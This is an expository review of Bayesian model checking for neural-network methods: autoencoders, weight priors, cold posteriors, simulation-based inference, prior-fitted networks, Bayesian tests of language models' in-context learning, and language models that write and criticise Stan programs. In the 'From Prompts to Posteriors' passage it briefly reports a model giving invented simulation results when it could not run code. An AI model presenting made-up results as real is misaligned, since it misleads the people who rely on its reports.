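Variational autoencoders fitted to heavy-tailed synthetic data gave p-values clustered near 0 and 1, but more elaborate models did no better. Autoencoders fitted to stock-index returns and handwritten digits gave p-values consistent with uniformity when the latent variables came directly from encoded observations. For the returns, the p-values were not uniform when the latent variables came from a diffusion model fitted to the encoded data.

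A model can also pass the check because its replicates copy the data. Dutta and Moran note that if the encoder exactly inverts the generating network, each replicate reproduces the observation it came from. They present this as a case in which the check stays calibrated despite a wrong prior, but it also means that the check has no power against such a model, whichever discrepancy is used. Every normalizing flow is exactly invertible, so a flow like Glow would pass this version of the check even without training.

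### Priors on the weights of a neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights and averages its predictions over the posterior. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such priors are hard to interpret, because a network has so many weights that their relation to the data is unclear. An analyst can instead examine the functions that the prior implies, by drawing many complete sets of weights from it and plotting the network's output for each. This is a prior predictive check, like the simulation of football scores that showed the problem with Stan's flat prior.

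For example, a network might have 1,000 hidden units that each output −1 or 1, and apply the logistic function to the weighted sum of these outputs to get a probability. If each weight has a standard normal prior, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$. For any given input, 88 per cent of draws from the prior then give a probability below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a network with ten hidden units. Dividing the weights' prior variance by the number of units removes this dependence on the network's size.

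Uncertainty about the weights is not a reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes an approximately Bayesian classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, the posterior narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting other kinds of image, approaching the performance of a network with a single fixed set of weights. The posterior measures uncertainty about how to sort images into the three classes, not about whether an image belongs to any of them.

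### Cold posteriors

Bayesian neural networks sometimes predict better when the analyst artificially sharpens the posterior. A cold posterior raises the usual one to a power greater than 1:

$$p_T(\theta\mid y)\propto\big(p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T},\qquad T<1$$

Cooling the posterior ($T<1$) keeps the most probable weights the same but concentrates the probability more tightly around them. If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, the ordinary posterior ($T=1$) gives the best predictions on average, as measured by log probability. If cooling consistently improves predictions, that is therefore evidence that at least one of these conditions fails.

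The cold posterior effect can have several causes, so it does not show what is wrong with a model. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean with a flat prior and assumes a noise variance of 4 when the real variance is 1. The posterior variance is then four times too large, and a temperature of $T=1/4$ corrects it exactly. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* reviews a similar explanation, in which a misspecified model overestimates the noise or underfits the data. A poor prior or inaccurate inference could also cause the effect, and it may depend on the network's architecture.

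*Priors Matter* (2025) studied cooling the posterior in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. It tested five temperatures with 50 runs each, and colder posteriors performed better in a set of simple video games. The paper treats this as a misspecification problem and focuses particularly on the prior. It also cites a proof that changing the temperature does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample.

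The absence of a cold posterior effect on a large dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model is well specified. After a few hundred tosses of a coin with heads probability 0.9, the two-hypothesis model from the first section would predict heads with probability 0.6 at $T=1$ and at every lower temperature.

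## Checks when a neural network computes the posterior

Many scientific models exist only as simulators, programs that turn parameter values into random data. An epidemiologist can simulate an outbreak from an infection rate but usually can't calculate the likelihood, because that would mean averaging over every course the outbreak could have taken. Simulation-based inference avoids this calculation by training a neural network on simulated data to infer the parameters. The analyst then uses the network's output in place of the exact posterior, and so has to check the network as well as the model.

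### Training a network to invert a simulator

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the method with a thrown ball. Their simulator takes the angle of the throw, adds a random tailwind and measurement error, and returns a distance. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw an angle from the prior and simulate a distance.
2. Repeat this, 1,000 times in their example.
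3. Train a network $q$ that takes a distance and outputs a distribution over angles.
4. Give the network a real distance, and use its output as the posterior.

Training minimises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid y)\big]$$

and the exact posterior gives the lowest possible value. For a distance of 13 metres the trained network's output has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there. Inference is amortized because the analyst pays for the training once, and every later posterior costs almost nothing.

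The average covers only simulated data, so training barely constrains the network's output for datasets that the simulator hardly ever produces. In the earlier example, with a standard normal prior, noise variance 1 and an observation of 10, the exact posterior is centred at 5. A simulated observation is as extreme as 10 only about once in $10^{12}$ runs, and a million training examples would almost certainly include none beyond 8. The network therefore has to extrapolate, and it might return a narrow posterior around 3 or around 10.

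In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured the network's error with a model of human reaction times. The model's likelihood was available, so they could compare the network's posterior with one from a conventional sampler. On data simulated from the model, the two posteriors matched almost perfectly, with a median distance of 0.25. When very fast guesses made up 10 per cent of the observations, the distance rose to 2.66. Very slow responses raised it only to 0.55. Both methods assumed the same wrong model, so the gap between them comes from the network.

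A misplaced prior causes the same problem, because the prior determines which parameter values appear in the training data. More data may not correct a network trained on few examples from the relevant region, so Schmitt and colleagues count a misplaced prior as misspecification.

### Comparing real and simulated summaries

Their detection method uses a part that many of these networks already have. A summary network $h$ compresses each dataset to a short list of numbers, and a second network turns those numbers into a posterior. The method has five steps:

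1. Train both networks together, and add a penalty that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution:
$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid h(y))\big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(h(y),\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$
Here MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance described earlier, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty.
2. Simulate many new datasets and compute their summaries.
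3. Compute the summaries of the real datasets, and measure the MMD between the two sets.
4. Repeatedly simulate as many datasets as there are real ones, and measure their MMD in the same way.
5. Raise an alarm if the real value exceeds 95 per cent of the simulated values.

This amounts to Box's prior predictive check with a discrepancy that the network learns. It does not use the posterior, so an error in the posterior cannot distort it.

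Which faults the test misses depends on what the summaries keep. In one experiment, the task was to estimate two means from 100 observations, with the noise variance assumed known. Two summaries are enough, since the posterior depends on the data only through the two sample means. With two summaries, the test detected misplaced priors but missed a wrong noise variance and contaminated data. The evidence about the likelihood lay in what the sufficient summaries left out, as in the factorisation of Evans and Moshonov. With four summaries, the test detected all of these faults.

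When the noise was wrong, however, the network with four summaries approximated the model's exact posterior less closely than the network with two. Schmitt and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between detecting a fault and being robust to it. But this robustness is limited, because it only means staying close to the exact posterior of a wrong model. If the model understates the noise, that posterior is too narrow, as in the earlier Poisson example, and the two-summary test gives no warning.

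The test's power also depends on the number of real datasets. For a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, Schmitt and colleagues simulated data from three altered models. With five simulated epidemics, the test detected each alteration almost every time. With one epidemic, its power was 99.8 per cent when the altered model lacked public interventions, 79 per cent when it lacked the model of case reporting, and 63 per cent when it lacked a group of infected carriers. The test did not detect misspecification in the real German data from March and April 2020, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong for a single time series, because the test would miss the third alteration more than a third of the time.

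An alarm does not measure how much harm the misfit does. Another network inferred the style of handwritten digits after training on the digits 0 to 4. All the new digits, 5 to 9, were far from the training data. The digit 9 was furthest, at a distance of 5.7 against 3.5 to 4.0 for the others, yet the network's error was smallest for 9. The test also treats the real datasets as draws from the prior, so a hundred patients with similar parameters can raise an alarm even if each patient's data would be unremarkable alone.

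### Bad simulator or bad inference

Simulation-based calibration is the standard test of an amortized network. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset using that value, and asks the network for, say, 99 posterior draws. If the network's posteriors are exact, the original value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among those draws. If the ranks pile up at the extremes over many repetitions, this indicates that the posteriors are too narrow.

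This procedure uses no real data, so it cannot detect misspecification. A network trained on simulated Poisson counts can pass perfectly even if the real counts vary six times as much as a Poisson distribution predicts. The test also averages over the prior, so it can miss errors on rare datasets, and a network that always returned the prior, whatever the data, would pass.

Posterior predictive checks do use the real data, but their results depend on errors in both the simulator and the network. Suppose the observation is 3 under the standard normal prior above. The exact posterior has mean 1.5 and passes the check, with a one-sided p-value of 0.11. If the network returned a posterior of the same width centred on −1, the p-value would be 0.0005, although nothing is wrong with the simulator. A network error can also hide a real misfit. If the observation is 10, the exact posterior fails the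 check (p = 0.00002), but a network posterior of the same width wrongly centred on 10 would pass with a p-value of 0.5. Schmitt and colleagues therefore call such checks an indirect measure of misspecification.

If the likelihood is available, the analyst can separate the two causes by running a conventional sampler on the same dataset. Without a likelihood, the analyst can search directly for parameter values at which the simulator produces data like the real data. If no such values exist, the simulator is misspecified, whatever the network returns.

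Network error and model misspecification also need different repairs. Schmitt and colleagues propose using the network for most datasets and a slower method for those that a check flags. The slower method corrects the network's error, but if the model is wrong, it still returns that model's posterior. To correct the model, one can add nuisance parameters, such as an unknown detector setting, and average over them. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) warn in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* that such parameters may be unable to describe the simulator's error, and that adding many of them makes the simulations and networks require much more computation.

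### Conflict checks without a likelihood

The test of Evans and Moshonov needs the prior predictive density of a summary $S$, which a simulator does not provide. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, obtain it by training one network for the posterior and another for the likelihood of $S$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(S)=\frac{p(\theta)\,p(S\mid\theta)}{p(\theta\mid S)}$$

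at any value of $\theta$. Calibrating the test means repeating this for many simulated values of $S$, each with its own posterior. Amortization makes that affordable. With exact networks, every $\theta$ would give the same answer, so large differences between values of $\theta$ are a sign of error in the networks. Wang and colleagues average over posterior draws to reduce the effect of such errors.

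Another check, which extends a 2021 method, tests whether two summaries of the data conflict. The posterior given the first summary serves as the prior for the second, and the analyst then checks for prior-data conflict. One example fits a Poisson model to five counts: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The sample mean is 1 and the sample variance is 5, although both should estimate the same parameter. With the variance as the first summary, the test gave p-values of 0.003 and 0.039 under two different priors. An exact calculation also shows that the data are unusual. If five events are independent and each is equally likely to fall in any of the five counts, the probability that they all fall in the same one is 1/625, or 0.0016.

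The order of the summaries matters. The mean is sufficient for a Poisson model, so once it is known, the variance adds no information about the parameter, and the test cannot find a conflict when the mean comes first. Wang and colleagues advise trying both orders when the right one is unclear.

The paper mainly aims to replace a single prior with a class of priors defined by an upper and a lower curve. A check on the class tests whether every prior in it conflicts with the data. For the two summaries, this check gave 0.793, compared with 0.003 and 0.039 for the priors at the edges of the class. A wide class can therefore mask a fault in the likelihood, and Wang and colleagues prefer the separate checks for finding one. The networks can also be least accurate where a conflict would appear. When the variance was the only summary, calibration plots suggested that one of the two posteriors was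 unreliable.

### Comparing two kinds of posterior

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* takes a different approach, first published in December 2025. It compares the ordinary posterior with a distribution $Q$ chosen to predict well, which minimises

$$-\sum_i\log\int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

The ordinary posterior minimises the same expression with the logarithm inside the integral. Having the logarithm outside lets $Q$ mix parameter values when a mixture predicts better than any single value. If the model is right, both distributions should concentrate on the true value as data accumulate. If $Q$ stays spread out while the ordinary posterior narrows, the model is probably wrong.

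The coin model that allows heads probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.6 shows when this comparison works. If the true probability is 0.4, an equal mixture of the two values matches it exactly, so $Q$ keeps both values while the posterior concentrates on one. If the true probability is 0.9, no mixture improves on 0.6, so $Q$ and the posterior both concentrate there and comparing them doesn't reveal the misspecification.

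The paper's main application is seismic tomography, which reconstructs the speed of waves underground from their travel times. Comparing the two distributions by eye distinguished a correct model from one with the sensors in the wrong places. A formal test requires fitting both distributions to many simulated datasets, which was impractical here. The algorithm needs the gradient of the likelihood, so it does not apply directly to a simulator whose likelihood cannot be calculated.

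### Prior-fitted networks

A prior-fitted network amortizes prediction instead of parameter estimation. Its developers draw millions of synthetic datasets from a prior over ways of generating data, and train the network to predict hidden labels in each dataset from the labelled examples. A user then supplies a real table of labelled examples, called the context, and a new case, and the network outputs a probability for each possible label in one pass. The posterior predictive distribution under the synthetic prior minimizes the average loss, so training moves the network's predictions toward it.

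Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such networks approximate that distribution in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* They used a prior simple enough for a sampler to provide a reference, and ran 24 chains for each dataset. The network came very close to the reference, and the remaining gap was concentrated on a small share of inputs.

Real data add other errors, which the paper separates. Let $R$ be the network's average log loss on real tasks, and $H$ the loss of someone who knows the true distribution in each task. Then

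$$R-H=\text{coverage}+\lambda\,(\text{amortization}+\text{context}+\text{transport})+(1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of real tasks that the training prior could have generated. The terms group into three kinds of error:

- Amortization error is the average divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution to the network's output, under the training prior.
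- Context error is the loss that even exact Bayesian prediction incurs because the context is finite.
- Prior error covers the other three terms. Coverage measures how far real tasks lie from the nearest ones the prior can express. Transport is positive if real tasks are concentrated where the network does badly, and off-support is the network's further gain or loss on tasks outside the prior.

Suppose a network learns the coin model, in which the probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.6. If the true probability is 0.6, the network's uncertainty between the two values after a few tosses is context error. If it outputs 0.58 after thousands of tosses, the difference from 0.6 is amortization error. If the true probability is 0.9, even a perfect network would predict 0.6 after many tosses, and the difference from 0.9 is prior error. More training on the same prior reduces only the amortization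 error.

### Disagreement between networks

For realistic priors no reference posterior is available, so a natural check is to train several networks independently and see whether their predictions agree. If $p$ is the exact answer, $q_1,\dots,q_K$ are the networks' predictions and $\bar q$ is their average, then

$$\frac1K\sum_k\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)+\Delta$$

The term $\Delta$ is zero only if the networks agree, and averaging their predictions removes it. The other term is the error they share, which we cannot detect by measuring how much they disagree.

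Suppose the exact probability is 0.5. A network that outputs either 0.2 or 0.8 has a divergence of 0.22. If one network outputs 0.2 and another 0.8, their disagreement accounts for all of that divergence, but if both output 0.8, there is no disagreement. Networks trained on the same prior also share its errors by design, so any number of them could agree on 0.6 for the 0.9 coin.

Hülskamp and colleagues found that the disagreement also persists with more training data. As the number of training datasets grew, the part of the error due to limited training data fell roughly in proportion, by a factor of 30 to 50 overall. But the rate at which networks chose different labels levelled off after about 10,000 datasets, falling after that only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent for one architecture and from 6.7 to 3.7 per cent for another. They think the remaining disagreement occurs on inputs that are rare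 under the prior and so contribute little to training.

The networks disagreed more on datasets outside the prior's support, so disagreement can sometimes indicate an error in the prior too. But they may also agree on such datasets, because training does not determine whether they extrapolate in the same way. Averaging their predictions is useful regardless. In one benchmark, an ensemble of eight full-size networks predicted better than its average member on all 51 datasets.

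### Monitoring for harmful shifts

Prior-fitted networks also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the context. If a hospital's patients change, the predictions can deteriorate without any visible sign. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose a monitor called CALD that needs no labels for the new cases. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled familiar cases as an anchor.
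2. Take a batch of new cases and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Briefly retrain the network's final layers to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting its own recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Record the loss on the anchor, and restore the original network.
5. Do the same with many batches of familiar cases, and raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the lowest 5 per cent of theirs.

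If the batch is familiar, the two training goals conflict because the same features support the predictions on both the batch and the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the network can change its predictions on the batch with less effect on the anchor set, so the loss falls further.

With $K$ calibration batches and a level of $\alpha$, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha+1/(K+1)$, or about 7 per cent for 50 batches and a 5 per cent level. This bound holds only if the analyst fixes the settings in advance. In the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate partly from known shifted data, so the bound does not apply to those results, although a fixed learning rate performed similarly on average.

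The comparison covered CALD and 15 other monitors on 14 datasets. Seven of the shifts were harmful, meaning they reduced accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. The table averages the published rates for two prior-fitted networks, TabICL and TabPFN, and three of the other monitors.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
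| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on the network's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best trade-off. On these averages its advantage is modest, since a monitor that uses only the network's highest class probability detected harmful shifts just as often. With either network, CALD also raised an alarm nearly every time on two of the harmless shifts, in bank marketing and diabetes data. These alarms do not count as false under the guarantee, because the distribution had changed.

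The paper proves a theorem that the anchor loss is lower for shifted data, but states that the theorem covers only severe shifts. The theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where it was estimated. Measured directly, the conflict between the two training goals was stronger for familiar data on nine of the ten. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the monitor will work.

The monitor cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the inputs do not change, because an unlabelled batch contains no evidence of it. CALD compares real cases with other real cases, so if the whole problem lies outside the training prior, the calibration batches share the fault and the comparison gives no reason for an alarm. The monitor can therefore detect a change since the context was collected, but not prior error that was present from the start.

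### Checking a predictive engine

Prior-fitted networks can also be used in predictive Bayesian inference, which replaces the prior and likelihood with a rule for predicting the next observation from the earlier ones. In *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, Frazier and Wang (2026) call this rule the predictive engine. The analyst uses it to extend the real data with a long simulated sequence, computes the quantity of interest from the extended data, and repeats the process. The distribution of the computed values serves as the posterior.

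Frazier and Wang show that this posterior's width comes from the engine. For a mean that the engine predicts correctly, the coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval approaches

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.96\,\frac{s_{\text{engine}}}{s_{\text{true}}}\right)-1$$

where the two $s$ values are the standard deviations of the engine's predictions and of the real data. Other quantities can fare much worse. With a Gaussian engine and skewed data from a gamma distribution, the interval for the mean had close to its nominal coverage. The interval for the median contained the true value 48 per cent of the time with 100 observations and 0.5 per cent with 500. A Gaussian engine makes the median equal the mean, so more data only narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

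The proposed remedy is a posterior predictive check on datasets simulated from the engine. For the gamma data, a check of the variance never rejected the Gaussian engine, while a check of skewness rejected it in at least 99 per cent of simulations. When the data were Gaussian, the skewness check rejected that engine 3 to 4.5 per cent of the time. In data on 2,139 patients from an HIV trial, a Gaussian engine passed a chi-squared check but failed a check of extreme residuals. An engine based on the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution passed both.

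Frazier and Wang tested only these simple engines, but the check needs only simulated data, so an analyst could apply it to a prior-fitted network. A failure would mean that the network's predictions do not match the data, but it would not show whether the training prior is poor or the network approximates that prior's predictions poorly.

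## Checks on language models and by language models

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. If the text is a list of worked examples, such as patients' symptoms with their diagnoses, the model can predict the next patient's diagnosis without further training, an ability called in-context learning. Like a prior-fitted network, the model turns a dataset into predictions in one pass, but nobody wrote down the prior that its training implies. A posterior predictive check needs draws from a posterior, so an analyst first has to check whether the predictions come from any Bayesian model.

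### The martingale property

Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about exchangeable data, such as the results of patients in a trial, whose order carries no information. If a model treats datasets of any length as exchangeable, its predictions match those of a Bayesian model whose observations are independent given some parameter $\theta$. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test one consequence, the martingale property. Given the first $n$ observations, the model must assign the same distribution to the next observation as to one several steps later:

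$$p(y_{n+1}=y\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)=p(y_{n+k}=y\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

The right-hand side averages over everything the model might generate in between. The predictions may change as the model adds its own samples to the data, but they must not change on average, because those samples contain no new information about the world.

For the earlier dataset of seven ones in twenty outcomes, a uniform prior gives the next outcome an 8/22 probability of being a one. If the model samples a one, the probability rises to 9/23, and if it samples a zero, the probability falls to 8/23. The weighted average of these is still 8/22. In contrast, a forecaster whose probability of heads is always halfway between 0.5 and the observed proportion would forecast 0.60 after 70 heads in 100 tosses. If it then generates 100 more tosses from its own forecasts, the forecast falls to about 0.57 on average, and it keeps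 drifting towards 0.5 as more tosses are generated. No prior produces these forecasts, because under any prior the average forecast would stay at 0.60.

Such drift would matter to a company that stopped a trial halfway and used a language model to predict the missing patients' results. The prediction for a given patient could depend on how many other patients' results the model had predicted first.

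Passing the martingale test proves less than failing it, because a forecaster can have the martingale property without being Bayesian. For example, a forecaster who moves the predicted probability a tenth of the way towards each new outcome has the property, but gives recent outcomes more weight, which a Bayesian would not do if the order of the data were irrelevant. The property also does not show whether a model fits real data. The coin model that allows only 0.2 and 0.6 as the probability of heads has it exactly, even after 18 heads in 20 tosses, a result that neither value fits well.

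### Drift in language models

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model a dataset, had it generate more data, and compared the drift in the generated data with the range expected from a reference Bayesian model.

- In the first experiment, the data were 50 binary outcomes. Most models stayed within the range when they generated 25 more outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations became more frequent when they generated 100.
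- In the second, the data were 100 draws from a normal distribution. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main comparison.
- In the third, the data were sentences about 80 invented patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease. Both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated from the reference.

The researchers kept the generated sequences short because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one within 100 steps. They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank with more data. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than it would under Bayesian inference. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

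Newer models can do much better when the task states the prior and likelihood. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein, described every probability in the prompt, and asked for the posterior after each of up to six experiments. The models' answers stayed close to the exact posterior when they used step-by-step reasoning, but soon diverged from it when they didn't. With this reasoning, Gemma 4 31B identified the right protein as well as exact Bayesian inference did. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could report invented results when it had no way to run one. Its answers came close to the right posterior once it could run code.

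These results are compatible with the 2024 findings, because the two studies test different abilities. A model can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a prior given in its prompt and still drift when it predicts from the prior it learned in training. Filbry and colleagues also found evidence that models lack a single stable set of beliefs. When they asked models for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations, the answers usually broke the rules of probability in more than half of cases. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

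Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for drift in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model the same question many times in a row, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt, and recorded its exact probabilities at each step. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently drawn answers into the prompt reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones.

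Stable beliefs were not necessarily better. On a test of common sense, Llama answered 78 per cent of questions correctly when asked once. The beliefs estimated from its repeated answers, with no extra answers in the prompt, were right only 50 per cent of the time. Adding five answers to the prompt brought accuracy back to 78 per cent but nearly doubled the calibration error, from 0.11 to 0.20. Combining the added answers with fine-tuning cut the error to 0.07. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibrated predictions.

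### Generative predictive p-values

If the predictions do come from a Bayesian model, an analyst can check that model without seeing $\theta$. A long enough dataset generated at one value of $\theta$ identifies that value, so the analyst can use the dataset in place of $\theta$. In the example of seven ones in twenty outcomes, the model can extend the data with thousands of its own samples, over many separate runs. The proportion of ones settles at a different value in each run, and across runs those values follow the Beta(8, 14) posterior.

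Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, turn this idea into a held-out check:

1. Put $n$ real examples in the prompt and hold others back.
2. Let the language model generate another example, add it to the prompt, and repeat until the prompt holds $N$ examples. This replaces a draw of $\theta$ from the posterior.
3. Keep that extended prompt fixed, and generate a replicated dataset from it, each example independently of the others.
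4. Compute the discrepancy for the replicated and the held-out data. The paper uses the average negative log probability per token (a word or part of a word), given the extended prompt.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times, and report the proportion of runs in which the replicated data have at least as large a discrepancy as the held-out data.

A small p-value means that the real examples are less probable under the model than the examples it generates. The paper proves that this p-value equals the posterior predictive p-value of the hidden Bayesian model if the extension is infinitely long. The proof uses Doob's theorem on the convergence of posteriors. It assumes that the data are independent given $\theta$, that different values of $\theta$ imply different distributions, that the log-likelihood has a finite average size under the prior, and that the spaces involved meet some technical conditions.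 Its most important assumption is that the predictions come from a Bayesian model, or nearly do, which the martingale tests call into question.

Jesson and colleagues leave the error from a finite extension to later work, but the coin example gives an idea of its size. With a uniform prior and $n$ observed tosses, $m$ generated tosses reproduce a fraction $m/(m+n+2)$ of the posterior variance. For $n=20$, this fraction is 90 per cent with 200 generated tosses but 31 per cent with ten.

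The experiments tested whether small p-values identify tasks that a model cannot do.

- For tables of numbers, the researchers trained a network on random curves of certain kinds and tested it on curves of another kind, with extensions of 200 examples. When they compared the results with an exact Bayesian model, the p-values moved closer to the exact ones as the extension grew from 2 to 100 examples.
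- For images, they trained a network on small pictures of house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits and on photographs of animals and vehicles, with extensions of eight images.
- For language, they used Llama 2 7B, which could classify film reviews and news topics but did little better than guessing on two other tasks, such as judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing. The extensions had ten examples.

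In all three settings, the check was more accurate than always giving the most common answer, at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. A version that skips the extension needs less computation and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more of the tasks the model could not do.

The language result is based on four datasets, which differ in more than difficulty. Each p-value came from only 20 replications, so it could not fall between 0 and 0.05. The check is also one-sided, so unfamiliar data would pass if the model assigns it too high a probability. Nalisnick and colleagues found this problem in a model trained on photographs but not in one trained on house numbers. Jesson and colleagues used the second kind, so their experiment avoided the harder case.

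### Programs that run but are statistically wrong

Language models also write Bayesian models for people as probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program is code that specifies a prior and a likelihood, from which software such as Stan computes the posterior. Ordinary software tests can confirm that the program runs, but a program that wrongly assumes the counts are Poisson will also run.

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how well standard checks detect such faults. They wrote 20 specifications, each pairing a correct program with a faulty one that still runs. The faults cover 14 kinds of misspecification, such as a wrong likelihood, a missing variable or a prior in conflict with the data. They used ten random datasets for each specification, for a total of 200 cases.

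| Check | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out score, compared with the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus comparison with a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus comparison with the best of several standard models | 78% | 2% |
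| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration detected faults no more often than it raised false alarms, as expected of a test that uses no real data. The 88 per cent is an upper bound because it relies on having the correct program, and an analyst who had that would not need the check. Without the correct program, the realistic range is 62 to 78 per cent.

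The posterior predictive checks used four discrepancies: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros. A check raised an alarm when its value fell in the most extreme 1 per cent of either tail. Four calibrated checks with that rule could raise false alarms up to 8 per cent of the time, but these raised none, probably because posterior predictive p-values are conservative. The full set of checks detected only 26 per cent of the cases in which a program used the wrong formula to link predictors to a probability or rate, because those programs often still matched the data on the four listed features. The 2 per cent false alarm rate is optimistic because Xu and colleagues left out mixture models and Bayesian neural networks, for which the sampler failed even on the correct program.

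The results of a check can also guide a repair. In a test of fifteen language models on four faults that nobody could spot from the code alone, the models produced a correct program 46 per cent of the time when given feedback from the statistical checks. The rate was 36 per cent when they were asked for a correction without any feedback, and it fell to 27 per cent when they were told, truthfully but irrelevantly, that the software tests had passed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the three rates were 100, 75 and 25 per cent.

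Xu and colleagues then asked nine language models to write programs from scratch. The share of running programs that were misspecified ranged from 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini. For seven of the more capable models, feedback from the checks led to repairs of 84 per cent of the misspecified programs, compared with 71 per cent for a code review by another language model. The repair procedure stops once a program scores nearly as well as the correct one. Real users could not make that comparison, so their success rates may be lower.

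### Language models as critics

A fixed list of discrepancies misses faults that its writers did not anticipate. A language model can propose discrepancies to suit each dataset, but a critic that tries enough discrepancies will find an apparent fault in any model. Kruschke found one even in the model that had generated his data.

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) limits the search for discrepancies in advance. The system gives a language model the statistical model's code and a description of the dataset, but neither the data nor the predictions. The language model writes 24 discrepancies as short Python functions. The system computes a posterior predictive p-value for each and multiplies it by 24 (the Bonferroni correction). To count as significant at the 5 per cent level, a discrepancy needs an original p-value of about 0.002 or less. The correction works because the language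 model chose the tests without seeing the results, so the number of tests is known.

It also requires many replicated datasets. With only 100, an observed value larger than all the replicated values gives a p-value of 0, and multiplying by 24 leaves it at 0. For a calibrated discrepancy, this happens by chance about once in 100 times.

In simulations with known faults, such as a normal model for heavy-tailed data, the system's false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level. The system detected more faults than checks of the mean and variance with the same false alarm rate. Li and colleagues also simulated radon measurements that depended on the floor of the house, and fitted a model that ignored the floor. Of 20 criticisms, five passed a 1 per cent threshold, and four of those identified the missing variable. A language model that only compared the data with the predictions gave general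 advice, and revisions based on it often added irrelevant variables.

On real datasets, revisions based on the criticisms improved the predictive score by more than two standard errors in 82 per cent of cases. That figure is somewhat inflated because it counts the best of several revisions each time. Because the data were hidden from the system, it overlooked the negative weights predicted for mesquite bushes, which a single plot would have shown.

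In *AgentBayes*, by Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, one language-model agent freely explores the data and the fitted models, writing code and looking at plots, and reports what the models miss. A second agent then uses the report to write several new Stan programs. After a number of rounds, the system selects the program with the best leave-one-out score, which measures how well a model predicts each observation from the others.

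In a dataset of 12,573 real radon measurements, the exploring agent found that about 2 per cent of the houses had a floor number of 9, apparently a code rather than a ninth floor. An expert's published model had treated this code as a number. The agent also found that uranium levels varied within 73 of 386 counties, although each county should have had a single value. The researchers traced this to a processing error that had merged counties with the same name in different states. The final model's score was 734 points better than the expert's. Without the exploring agent, the system found neither problem but still improved the score by 448 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on that agent.

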